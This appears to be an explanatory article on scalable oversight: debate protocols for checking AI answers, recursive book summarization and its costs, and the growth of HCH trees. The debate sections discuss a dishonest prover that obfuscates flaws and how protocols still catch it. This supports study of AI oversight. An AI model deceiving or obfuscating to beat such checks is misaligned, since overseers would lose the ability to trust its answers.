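In prover-estimator debate, the protocol from the 2025 paper on obfuscation, the critic (now called the estimator) only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims, not find the flaw. The defender (now called the prover) picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the last level the estimate is compared with a human judgment. The prover earns points for correctly pointing out errors in the estimates, and the stakes rise with each level.

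Suppose that one of five subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each an 80 percent chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 1/5. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error is at most 1/25, and after six levels it is at most 1/15,625. So a prover who also can't locate the flaw gains almost nothing.

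But the estimator can treat a correct argument the same way. If all five subclaims are true and essential, giving each an 80 percent chance makes the whole argument look doubtful, though no single estimate is far off. An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that when no subclaim's probability is off by more than δ, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρδ. The stability parameter ρ is lower for more stable arguments. Suppose a claim rests on what most studies found, and two-thirds of the studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

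A critic who picks branches at random catches an error about once in b^d debates on average, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. With b = 5 and d = 6, the random critic takes about 15,625 debates, and prover-estimator debate takes about 64 if ρ is 2 or 4,096 if ρ is 4. These bounds are from the corrected version of July 2026, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed an error in the definition of stability.

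Each of these debates can be expensive for the estimator. Its work is at most on the order of

b · 2^(3b) · n · d³/η²

calls to the prover, where n is the length of the question in bits and η is the average advantage that a dishonest prover can still gain. For b = 5, the part b · 2^(3b) alone is 163,840, more than ten times the number of leaves in the example.

The factor η matters even more in deep trees. Guaranteeing that the prover ends up answering almost all questions correctly requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), so the bound contains a factor of ρ^(2d+2). This factor grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is smaller than b. With b = 5 and ρ = 2, the factor grows fourfold per level while the tree grows fivefold. These are upper limits, and the actual amount of work could be lower. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security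 Institute, includes the question of whether one of the factors can be removed or shown to be necessary.

The honest prover also has to know the answers to all the subclaims, and at least one way of splitting the question has to be stable. If no split is stable, the protocol rejects even a correct answer. That makes the method less useful, but it doesn't let a dishonest prover win.

### Choosing a path at random

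*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made the most direct improvement by replacing the probability estimates with a random choice. The defender lists its subclaims and states which are true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on single subclaims, the critic objects and the defender loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it. After d levels, a human judges the leaf they reached.

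The critic gives each subclaim a weight and draws subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. It chooses the weights to have the smallest possible sum, provided that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is ρ, the same number as in prover-estimator debate. If the conclusion is false, the defender's wrong answers form such a set, so the critic draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The chance that the critic is still on a false claim after d levels is at least 1/ρ^d.

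For example, suppose a claim is true if most of its five subclaims are, and the defender says four of them are. Reversing any two of those four would overturn the claim, so each of the four gets a weight of ½ and ρ is 2. The table shows the result for a tree of depth six with the same pattern at every level. Each run ends with one human judgment.

| What the claim rests on | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer per run, at least | Runs for a 95% chance |
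|---|---|---|---|
| All five subclaims must be true | 5 | 1 in 15,625 | about 46,800 |
| Majority, three of five said to be true | 3 | 1 in 729 | about 2,180 |
| Majority, four of five said to be true | 2 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| Majority, all five said to be true | 5/3 | 1 in 21 | about 63 |

If every subclaim is essential, random paths take three times as many human judgments as checking every leaf once. If the evidence has some slack, they take about 1 percent as many, or fewer. In each run, the honest defender has to split only six claims and answer thirty subclaims, assuming it can answer each subclaim without working through everything below it.

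The argument about prime factors would fail immediately under these rules. A single interval containing a factor would overturn the conclusion, so the critic could object without knowing where the factors are.

Li, Xun and colleagues also strengthened the guarantee. In their new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side wins only on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy has to be fitted to the particular prover.

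They also proved that the number of runs can't be reduced much further. Any method that asks for human judgments without access to how people arrive at them needs a number of judgments at least proportional to ρ^d. This count includes judgments that the critic predicts for itself, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict this lower bound. The human in that method may look at only one step, but the critic has checked all of them.

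How useful this is depends on how much slack real arguments have. UK AISI expects most computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, an answer that starts by misinterpreting the question is wrong however good the evidence is. Adding one essential subclaim to a step raises that step's ρ by exactly 1, because the subclaim needs its own weight of 1. If ρ is otherwise 2 at every level of a six-level path, catching a false answer once takes 64 runs on average. Adding an essential subclaim at one level raises this to 96, and adding one at every level raises it to 729.

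Human error is another problem, because the bounds assume that people judge the leaves correctly, at least on average. Many people share the same biases, so asking more of them or repeating the debate doesn't remove the resulting errors.

A second model may not be necessary if the result can tolerate enough errors. Chen and colleagues have a single model carry out the computation and let the judge check some of the human judgments it relied on. Suppose the result can be wrong only if more than 1 percent of these judgments are wrong. If it is wrong, 299 random checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a wrong judgment, whether the computation relied on 15,625 judgments or a billion. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong judgments that the result can tolerate. The model has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the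 judge will check, and the structure of the computation has to be fixed from the start. Debate is more flexible because the defender can decide how to split a claim when the critic challenges it.

One wrong step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The debaters would use debate only for claims that depend on human judgment.

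## How many calls does recursive summarization need as texts get longer?

Summarizing a book requires reading all of it, since any passage may turn out to be important. If each call reads a fixed amount of text, the number of calls must grow at least in proportion to the book's length. Recursive summarization needs only about a tenth more calls than this minimum. A judge in a debate, by contrast, can skip most of the tree because the critic points to the step that matters.

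The main example is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole novels. They wanted to know whether people could train a model on a task that takes too long for them to check directly.

### From 200 passages to one summary

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, a program cuts it into parts of similar length, gets a summary of each part in the same way, and has the model summarize the summaries. The program cuts by a fixed rule, preferably at chapter breaks, so splitting takes no model calls, and each summary takes exactly one. In some newer systems, the model chooses the splits itself.

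The model was a version of GPT-3 that could handle 2,048 tokens per call, including its own output. This limit, the context window, largely determines the shape of the tree:

1. Each leaf is a passage of about 600 tokens, which the model reduces to at most 128.
2. At the next level, the program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model reduces them to at most 192 tokens.
3. Above that, the program joins up to 8 summaries at a time, sometimes as few as 2, until only one is left.

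An average book had about 200 leaves and 20 nodes at the level above. Wu and colleagues count levels from the bottom, and their trees typically reached a height of 3, which is the same as a depth of three. They don't give a total number of calls, but putting the 20 summaries in groups of up to 8 makes three nodes, and the final summary is one more, so the total is about 200 + 20 + 3 + 1 = 224 calls.

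The table extends this to other lengths, with groups of ten at the first level and groups of eight above it.

| Length of text in tokens | Leaves | Height | Calls | Calls per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 20 | 2 | 23 | 1.15 |
| 120,000 (average book) | 200 | 3 | 224 | 1.12 |
| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 4 | 2,230 | 1.12 |
| 12 million | 20,000 | 5 | 22,287 | 1.11 |

The ratio barely changes because each level has far fewer nodes than the one below. There is one node at height 1 for every 10 leaves, one at height 2 for every 80, and so on. In total, there are about 0.11 nodes above the leaves for each leaf, however many levels there are. With groups of 13 at the first level, the total is 0.09.

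The tree's height grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A tree of height 3 has room for 10 × 8 × 8 = 640 leaves, or 384,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. Adding another level makes room for a text eight times as long. This fits with Wu and colleagues' observation that trees rarely reached height 4 or more.

A full tree with branching factor b needs about 1/(b − 1) calls per leaf above the leaf level. *SVD-RAG* (2026) estimates about 100 summary nodes for 1,000 chunks of text, which corresponds to groups of about eleven. In *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026), a summary-tree method called RAPTOR needed 682 summaries for 1,918 chunks from 60 documents, so its groups averaged a little under four. That is more than three times as many summaries per chunk, but the number is still proportional to length. (Both systems store the chunks as they are, so the chunks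 themselves take no calls.) In *Beyond Chunking* (2025), the time to build a related kind of tree grew almost linearly with document length.

### The calls have to wait for each other

This tree takes a long time to finish even though it has only four levels, because calls have to wait for earlier summaries and can't all run in parallel. A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to understand without knowing what came before, so the model also gets the summaries of earlier passages, as many as fit in the window. The same happens at every higher level.

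So each leaf call after the first can start only when the previous one finishes. The longest chain runs through all 200 leaves and then the last node of each higher level, which makes 203 of the 224 calls. Running calls in parallel would save less than a tenth of the time.

The earlier summaries also add to the text the model has to process. After the first ten or so leaves, nearly every call fills its window, so the whole tree processes up to 224 × 2,048 tokens, or about 460,000, which is nearly four times the length of the book.

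### What the tree would cost people

Wu and colleagues thought having people do the whole tree of summarization tasks would be prohibitively expensive. They didn't publish a cost estimate, but their timings are enough to calculate a rough one.

The labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, or at least 13 hours in total. A leaf task took them 6.5 minutes, 2.5 to read and 4 to write. The paper also reports that writing a summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, which apparently includes summaries at the higher levels.

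- At 6.5 minutes each, 200 leaves take about 21.7 hours. The 24 higher nodes add 4 hours at 10 minutes each, for a total of about 26 hours.
- If all 224 nodes take 15 minutes, the total is 56 hours.

If people did every task in the tree, the work would therefore take about two to four times as much labor as one person working alone. In Ought's Mosaic sessions, it took roughly ten times as much. In recursive summarization, a program splits the text, and a passage of several hundred words usually makes some sense without the rest of the book.

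Most of the extra labor goes into writing. In the lower estimate, people spend over 13 hours writing 200 summaries that aren't needed once the tree is finished, compared with about an hour writing a single summary of a whole book. They spend about 8 hours reading the leaves, less than the 12 hours it took to read a whole book, though the books were different.

The labor is proportional to the length of the book both with and without the tree, so the factor between the two should stay about the same for longer books.

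### Why training was still cheap

Labelers never had to work through the whole tree. To train the model at a node, Wu and colleagues had an existing model produce all the summaries below it. A labeler then wrote a summary for that node or compared summaries the model had written. Each of these tasks was over 50 times faster than reading and summarizing a book. In the time that 100,000 of them took, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

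Labelers usually compared three pairs of summaries of the same passage, so they had to read it only once. A comparison at a leaf took about 1.8 minutes this way, while writing a summary took 6.5 minutes.

Labelers also didn't have to cover the whole tree. In one version, Wu and colleagues trained the model only on the first 10 to 13 leaves of each book and the node directly above them, or 11 to 14 of about 224 nodes (roughly 5 or 6 percent). This model did about as well on whole books as models trained on all levels. Human labor per training book therefore no longer depended on the book's length, and only the number of calls still grew with length.

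The savings had a downside. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given at that node, so a faithful summary of incorrect lower-level summaries could still get a good rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler further up the tree could not have noticed the mistake.

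Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the individual tasks at any level. Labelers also agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which made the training data for higher levels worse. A little over 5 percent of the best model's whole-book summaries scored 6 out of 7, and a little over 15 percent scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people who had read the book.

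More training on the higher levels didn't solve this, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation. Too little training on leaves probably wasn't the main reason. Leaves made up only about a third of the training tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, compared with almost nine-tenths of a real tree, but the last model also did worse at the higher levels.

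### One tree per question

A general summary leaves out most of the book, including many details that someone might ask about. Wu and colleagues tried to get around this by adding the question to every call. The model was told to answer it from the text in front of it or, if that was impossible, to summarize whatever was relevant. In a sample of 100 questions about books and film scripts, this gave 29 correct answers, compared with 10 from the ordinary summaries. (Some of the other questions had no chance, because the dataset had paired them with the wrong book.)

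Question-specific summaries need a separate tree for every question, so 30 questions about an average book take 30 × 224 = 6,720 calls. An ordinary summary would take 224 calls for the tree and 30 for the answers, or 254 in total. The question-specific trees thus take about 26 times as many calls for about three times as many correct answers.

For a fixed number of questions, the number of calls is still proportional to the length of the text. But people often have more questions about longer texts. If the number of questions also grows in proportion to length, a text twice as long needs four times as many calls.

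A more detailed index can avoid most of the reruns. Pham (2026), in *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis*, had GPT-5 answer 295 questions about ten film scripts in three ways:

- Giving the model the full script for every question took 12.0 million input tokens, and 52.9 percent of the answers were correct.
- DocETL, a system that splits the script into chunks and works through them again for every question, took 12.1 million tokens and got 57.3 percent right.
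- In Pham's own method, the model first compiled each script into a hierarchy of short pages about its characters, events and other facts. This took 2.1 million tokens. Answering all the questions from these pages took another 1.2 million, and 55.9 percent of the answers were correct.

Building the index takes about 210,000 tokens per script, or five times the length of the script. Each question then takes only about 4,000 tokens instead of 41,000, so the index saves tokens overall after about six questions per script. Using the index gave only about four fewer correct answers than DocETL, a much smaller loss than with the 2021 summaries, probably because the index keeps far more detail than a summary of a few hundred tokens.

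### When each call reads more than its own passage

The number of tokens can grow faster than the number of calls. Wu and colleagues avoided this only because the context window was so small. If every leaf call had included all the earlier leaf summaries, at 128 tokens each, those summaries alone would have come to about 2.5 million tokens for 200 leaves and about 10.2 million for 400. Doubling the length of the book would have roughly quadrupled this summary text.

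*Contextual retrieval*, a current method for preparing documents for search, similarly uses one call per chunk and includes the whole document each time. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) points out that the total input grows quadratically with document length unless the system can reuse the part that stays the same. For a 120,000-token document split into 200 chunks of 600 tokens, the model would read 24 million tokens. Providers often charge much less for repeated text, but if they charge anything per repeated token, the total charge still grows quadratically.

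### Larger windows, fewer leaves

A larger context window makes the tree smaller because each leaf can hold more text and each call above the leaves can combine more summaries.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) used the same kind of tree with leaves of 8,000 tokens. Its novels averaged about 133,000 tokens, so a typical one had about 17 leaves. It would have had about 220 with leaves of the 2021 size. The Llama 3.1 models had windows of 128,000 tokens and could have taken much larger leaves, but Ou and Lapata chose smaller ones so there would be enough merging to study.

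By late 2026, most books fit into a single leaf. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A book of 120,000 tokens needs 224 calls with the 2021 tree, 18 with leaves of 8,000 tokens and groups of eight, and one with Fable's window. For 12 million tokens, or about a hundred books, the 2021 tree needs 22,287 calls and the tree with 8,000-token leaves needs 1,716. Fable would need 15, made up of 14 leaves and one final call, with up to 900,000 tokens per leaf to leave some of the window free.

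For a fixed leaf size, the number of calls is still proportional to length. Larger windows only make the constant smaller.

They don't reduce cost by nearly as much as they reduce calls, because the model still has to read the whole text. On Fable, summarizing the average book in a single call would cost about $1 with a summary of 1,000 tokens. The 2021 tree would cost a little under $5 at most, even though it has 224 times as many calls. (Both figures leave out any tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers.)

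A single long call can also take more computation per token. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism relates every token to the others, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. One passage of 120,000 tokens has 200 times as many pairs of tokens as 200 passages of 600 tokens each. The total computation increases by less than that because attention is only one part of it.

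Models with smaller context windows still need trees. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), which tests how well models turn German court decisions into press releases, GPT-4o could read whole decisions, while smaller models had to merge summaries of parts. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses chunks of around 2,000 tokens for books. It also includes an alternative to the tree, in which the model updates one running summary after each chunk. This takes roughly one call per chunk, so it avoids most of the overhead of merging, but each call has to wait for the previous one to finish.

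### Does splitting still beat one call?

Splitting a text that fits into the context window can still be worthwhile if the model handles short texts better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* on texts of 128,000 tokens, using one call per chunk and one more to combine the results. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared splitting with not splitting on shorter documents. Its split version took the first chunk that yielded an answer, so it never combined information from several chunks.

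The table shows results from these experiments and from Ou and Lapata and Pham. The scales differ between rows, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Model | One call | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing novels, match with the facts in an expert's summary (Ou and Lapata) | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.2 | 42.2 |
| Summarizing books, word overlap with a reference summary (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.28 |
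| Questions about film scripts, percent correct (Pham) | GPT-5 | 52.9 | 57.3 |
| Trivia questions that one passage can answer (*ChunkRank*) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need several passages (*ChunkRank*) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.1 | 34.6 |
| Working out the name of a masked character (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The two results from Xu and colleagues use the best of several chunk sizes, which favors splitting. Ou and Lapata also had to cut the ends off novels that were too long for a single call.

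Splitting helped most with summaries by Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. With GPT-5 the advantage was only about 13 questions out of 295. Splitting didn't help, or made results worse, when the answer depended on combining distant parts of the text. For the masked character, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.17 with chunks of 64,000 tokens to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000.

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes the quality of a single call falls faster than in proportion to the length of the text, while the errors from splitting grow at most in proportion. If so, splitting is better beyond some length. That length differs between models. When the task was to look up a value in a long list, Llama 3.1 70B was always right up to 32,000 tokens but right only 15 percent of the time at 128,000, while GPT-4o was still always right at 128,000. As models get better at long texts, the length at which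 splitting becomes worthwhile increases.

Even where splitting helps, too many calls can make summaries worse. Llama's summaries scored 0.28 when each text was split into 16 chunks of 8,000 tokens. With 128 chunks of 1,000 tokens, the score fell to 0.16, lower than with a single call. Small chunks contain too little context, and the final call has many more pieces to combine.

Merging can also introduce errors. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. About 27 percent were false in the summary made by ordinary merging, compared with 20 percent in the one made by a single call. Adding key sentences from the original text to each merging step reduced this to 18 percent. One novel is not enough to establish the size of the difference, but adding these sentences makes sense because it gives the higher levels some of the evidence they lacked in the 2021 tree.

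A single call can now produce a usable summary of a very long novel. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens, each in one call. The longest had 488,101 tokens and would have needed about 900 calls in 2021. GPT 5.4's summaries skipped an average of 17 percent of the chapters, compared with 22 percent for the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia.

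But most of the models gave too much space to the ending, and having the full text made this worse. Some of their apparent skill may also come from memory, since they probably saw these old novels in training. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), summaries based on the full text were usually better than summaries from memory, but for *Ulysses* and a few other classics the summaries from memory were often better.

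Hicke and colleagues didn't test whether splitting the same novels would make coverage more even. Splitting didn't achieve this in 2021, when labelers complained that the recursive summaries focused too much on the earlier parts of the book.

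## Why do HCH trees grow exponentially with depth?

The tree for a book has only a few levels because each level shortens the text. HCH has no built-in depth limit. The people in it decide how deep it goes, since they can always consult another copy of the setup, and each extra level multiplies the number of people by the branching factor.

### HCH and its limited versions

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a person, Hugh, who can ask questions of a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Christiano proposed this as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude after thinking the matter through properly.

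The definition alone doesn't guarantee an answer. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. Hugh has to answer easy questions directly and, for harder ones, ask only simpler questions. Hugh can also pass along a count of how often the question has been split, so that copies further down know when to stop. If a chain of questions can lead back to an earlier one, more than one set of answers fits the definition. In one bad set, every copy gives an answer that persuades its reader to repeat it. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule such sets out.

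A version that people could actually run can limit either the depth or the total number of calls:

- **Depth limit.** HCH₀ is a person answering alone, and HCH_d is a person who can consult HCH_(d−1).
- **Budget limit.** In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to workers who have 15 minutes each. Workers divide this budget among their subquestions, as in Mosaic, and get back any unused part. HCH is the case in which n has no limit.

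A budget of 10,000 calls caps the tree at 10,000 workspaces but doesn't fix its shape. It's enough for a full binary tree of depth 12, with 8,191 workspaces, or for a chain of 10,000. The budget limits how deep a branching tree can get, but doesn't change how fast the tree grows with depth before it reaches that limit.

HCH also has a weak and a strong form. In weak HCH, people exchange only text, so everything a worker needs has to fit into a question short enough to read. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which are references to data that the reader can open or pass on unopened. Ought gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. Nobody could read the whole list as text, but a worker with a pointer to it can look at a few elements at a time. Pointers can also refer to consultants, so a worker can ask a consultant a follow-up question, or return to an earlier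 stage of the conversation and ask something else. "HCH" without a qualifier usually means the strong form.

Pointers let people delegate more kinds of work, but they don't make a full tree smaller. If a person has two consultants who each have two consultants of their own, the tree contains seven people with or without pointers.

### Each level doubles the tree

Amplification builds such a tree one level at a time. It starts with one person. After one step, that person has two copies to consult, which makes three people. After another step, each of those two consultants has two consultants too, which makes seven. The tree after n steps has one person at the top and two trees from the previous step below. This is the same pattern as in the task with the open digits, so the tree has 2^(n+1) − 1 people. Computer scientists write this growth as O(2^n), meaning at most some constant times 2^n,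 and here the constant is 2. With b consultants per person, it becomes O(b^n). The growth is exponential because the consultants never share work. If both of them need the same fact, each has a separate tree of people to work it out.

A reader of Christiano's post asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that this is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. The reader objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. This tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who would do about 4.4 million years of work in total, at 250 working days a year. Working in parallel, they would finish in ten days.

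Another alignment researcher has suggested aiming for much larger trees, with around 2^100, or 10^30, people. A full binary tree of depth 99 has 2^100 − 1 nodes. With enough people and 15 minutes per workspace, its 100 levels would take 25 hours to produce an answer.

If all 8 billion people on Earth worked 2,000 hours each in a year, they could fill 6.4 × 10¹³ workspaces. That is enough for a full binary tree of depth 44, which has 3.5 × 10¹³ workspaces, but not for one of depth 45, which has 7.0 × 10¹³. The tree of depth 99 would take them about 20 quadrillion years, more than a million times the age of the universe.

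| Labor by 8 billion people | Workspaces | Full depth with 2 subquestions each | Full depth with 10 subquestions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 44 | 13 |
| 1,000 years | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 54 | 16 |
| 1 million years | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | 19 |

Multiplying the labor by a thousand adds ten levels to a binary tree and only three to a tree with ten-way splits. Cheaper workers help just as little. If a model could do the work in each workspace for a millionth of a dollar, the tree of depth 99 would still cost more than 10²⁴ dollars. The researcher who suggested this tree hoped that a trained model could approximate its answers, and didn't expect anyone to build it node by node.

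### A chain of single steps

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, offers one way to study what such trees could do. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assumes that each person can solve any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Hubinger then asks which harder problems an ideal HCH could solve.

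Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

The proof has people imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has an internal state and a tape of symbols, and at each step it reads and changes one symbol. The person at the top writes down the machine's starting situation and gives it to a consultant. From then on, everyone does the same thing:

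1. Read the machine's state and the contents of its tape from the question.
2. Carry out one step of the machine.
3. If the machine has finished, report its answer. Otherwise, send the new situation to one consultant and report whatever answer comes back.

The machine uses only a polynomial amount of tape, so the description always stays short enough to send as text.

Each person in this procedure asks only one question, so the questions form a single chain with no branches, and the amount of work depends on the chain's length. A machine that eventually stops can't be in the same situation twice, because it would repeat itself forever. The number of possible situations therefore limits the number of steps. With 10 internal states and a tape of 100 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, there are 10 × 100 × 2^100 situations, or about 10³³. Many machines stop much sooner, but all known methods for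 the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponential time.

The steps in a chain also have to run one after another, so one with as many workspaces as the binary tree of depth 99 would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ years, while the tree would take 25 hours.

Some problems in PSPACE also split naturally into a branching tree. Suppose a game has 100 moves left, with two options each. To find out whether the player to move can win, we can ask what happens after each option, then ask the same about the next move, and so on. The tree has a depth of only 100 but about 2.5 × 10³⁰ nodes. The exponential work now comes from the number of branches, while the depth equals the number of moves.

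In strong HCH, a chain of people can run any program that eventually stops, however long a tape it needs. The tape is a linked list, and each person opens only the pointers to the cells next to the machine's position, so nobody has to read the whole tape. But the chain still needs one person for every step of the program.

### The same question thousands of times

Hubinger has since raised the result for weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A computation that runs for exponentially many steps can fill an exponentially long tape, and nobody could put that in a text message. The newer proof gets around this by never writing out the tape. People only ask two kinds of questions about it:

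- What is the machine's state after step i, and which symbol is at its current position? To answer this, a person asks for the same information after step i − 1, and for the symbols directly to the left and right at that time. That makes three subquestions.
- Which symbol is j cells away from the current position after step i? A person asks for the state and symbol after step i − 1, which shows what the machine wrote and how it moved. If it didn't just write the cell in question, the person also asks which symbol that cell held one step earlier. That makes at most two subquestions.

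The numbers i and j can be astronomically large, but a number with thirty digits still fits into a question.

This tree does branch, and it often repeats the same questions. The state after step i − 2 comes up three times, because all three subquestions of the first kind of question depend on it. Going back one step at a time, earlier states come up as many as 7, 17 and 41 times. To simulate just ten steps, people may have to answer the question about the starting state 3,363 times.

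Let A(i) be the largest possible number of nodes for the first kind of question and B(i) for the second. Then

A(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + 2B(i − 1) and B(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + B(i − 1), with A(0) = B(0) = 1.

In the long run, each further step multiplies these numbers by 1 + √2, or about 2.4. The number of different questions grows much more slowly. For a computation of T steps, the questions about the machine k steps before the end concern only cells up to k positions away, so there are at most 2k + 1 of them. Summing over all k from 0 to T gives at most (T + 1)² different questions.

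| Steps of the machine | Nodes in the tree, at most | Different questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 100 | 4 × 10³⁸ | 10,201 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁸³ | 1,002,001 |

A computer would run the machine's thousand steps in a tiny fraction of a second. The 10³⁸³ nodes come entirely from how people split the question, and caching would remove almost all of them.

But caching wouldn't make every problem in EXP quick to solve, because the number of steps can be exponential. If the machine takes 2^n steps for an input of length n, an input of length 10 leads to about a million different questions and one of length 20 to about a trillion. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems in EXP take exponential time with any method, so part of the work in solving them comes from the task itself.

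Repetition also occurs outside the Turing machine case. One commenter on Christiano's post described a tree that tries to prove a mathematical conjecture. The person at the top asks for three lemmas that would be enough for a proof, and the consultants ask for further lemmas. The tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times because that lemma is useful in many places.

### What the proofs don't say about ordinary questions

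Hubinger's proofs show that some strategy would give the right answers if every copy followed it perfectly, but not that people would come up with a good strategy for an ordinary question, or that such a question needs an exponentially large tree. Simulating a Turing machine by hand is also an extremely inefficient use of people, since each person contributes less than a computer does in a billionth of a second.

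Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the input, but people have fixed limits. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that they could solve any logic problem of a certain generally hard type if it had fewer than ten conditions, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is easy in general. For a question that would take an expert a week, whether each piece fits into 15 minutes matters more than the question's complexity class.

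Another commenter argued that if physical machines can only solve problems in P, nobody can build a system that does what ideal HCH does, so arguments that ideal HCH is safe wouldn't show that a real system is safe. Someone replied that trained models won't be perfectly optimal anyway, and that it's still useful to know what would happen if they were.

The argument also assumes that PSPACE contains problems that are not in P. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it, so it's conceivable that every problem in PSPACE has a fast method and that the exponentially long chains are unnecessary.

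### Does the size belong to the task?

A tree that solves a task puts an upper limit on how much work the task needs, but not a lower limit, because someone may find a better way to split the task. For example, the logic problem 3-SAT asks whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false," and at least one part has to hold.

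The obvious way to split a question about n true-or-false variables is to set the first variable to true in one subquestion and to false in the other, then do the same for each remaining variable. This gives a tree of depth n with 2^n leaves, one for every possible assignment. With 99 variables, the tree has about 10³⁰ nodes.

Using the conditions gives a better split. Every solution has to satisfy the example condition in one of three ways:

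- x is true, which leaves n − 1 variables.
- x is false and y is true, which leaves n − 2.
- x and y are both false and z is false too, which leaves n − 3.

The number of leaves is therefore at most L(n) = L(n − 1) + L(n − 2) + L(n − 3), which grows like 1.84^n. With 99 variables, the bound is roughly 10²⁶ leaves instead of 6 × 10²⁹. Each split has more branches, but the tree is thousands of times smaller because the subquestions are easier.

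Much better methods use random guesses. By 2026, researchers had reduced the number of tries to about 1.307^n for n variables, ignoring less important factors. That is about 3 × 10¹¹ tries for 99 variables. If each try fit into one workspace, 8 billion people working for a year could complete all of these tries about 200 times.

All these methods still take exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

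OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, and it even counts the solutions. An internal Claude model independently found another algorithm with no human input, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms are subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For large enough n, they take fewer steps than 1.307^n, 1.001^n or any other fixed base above 1 raised to the power n.

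"Large enough" here means far larger than any practical input. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is n times a factor that is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm behind this bound searches exhaustively whenever the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers use, which learns a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating the same mistake.

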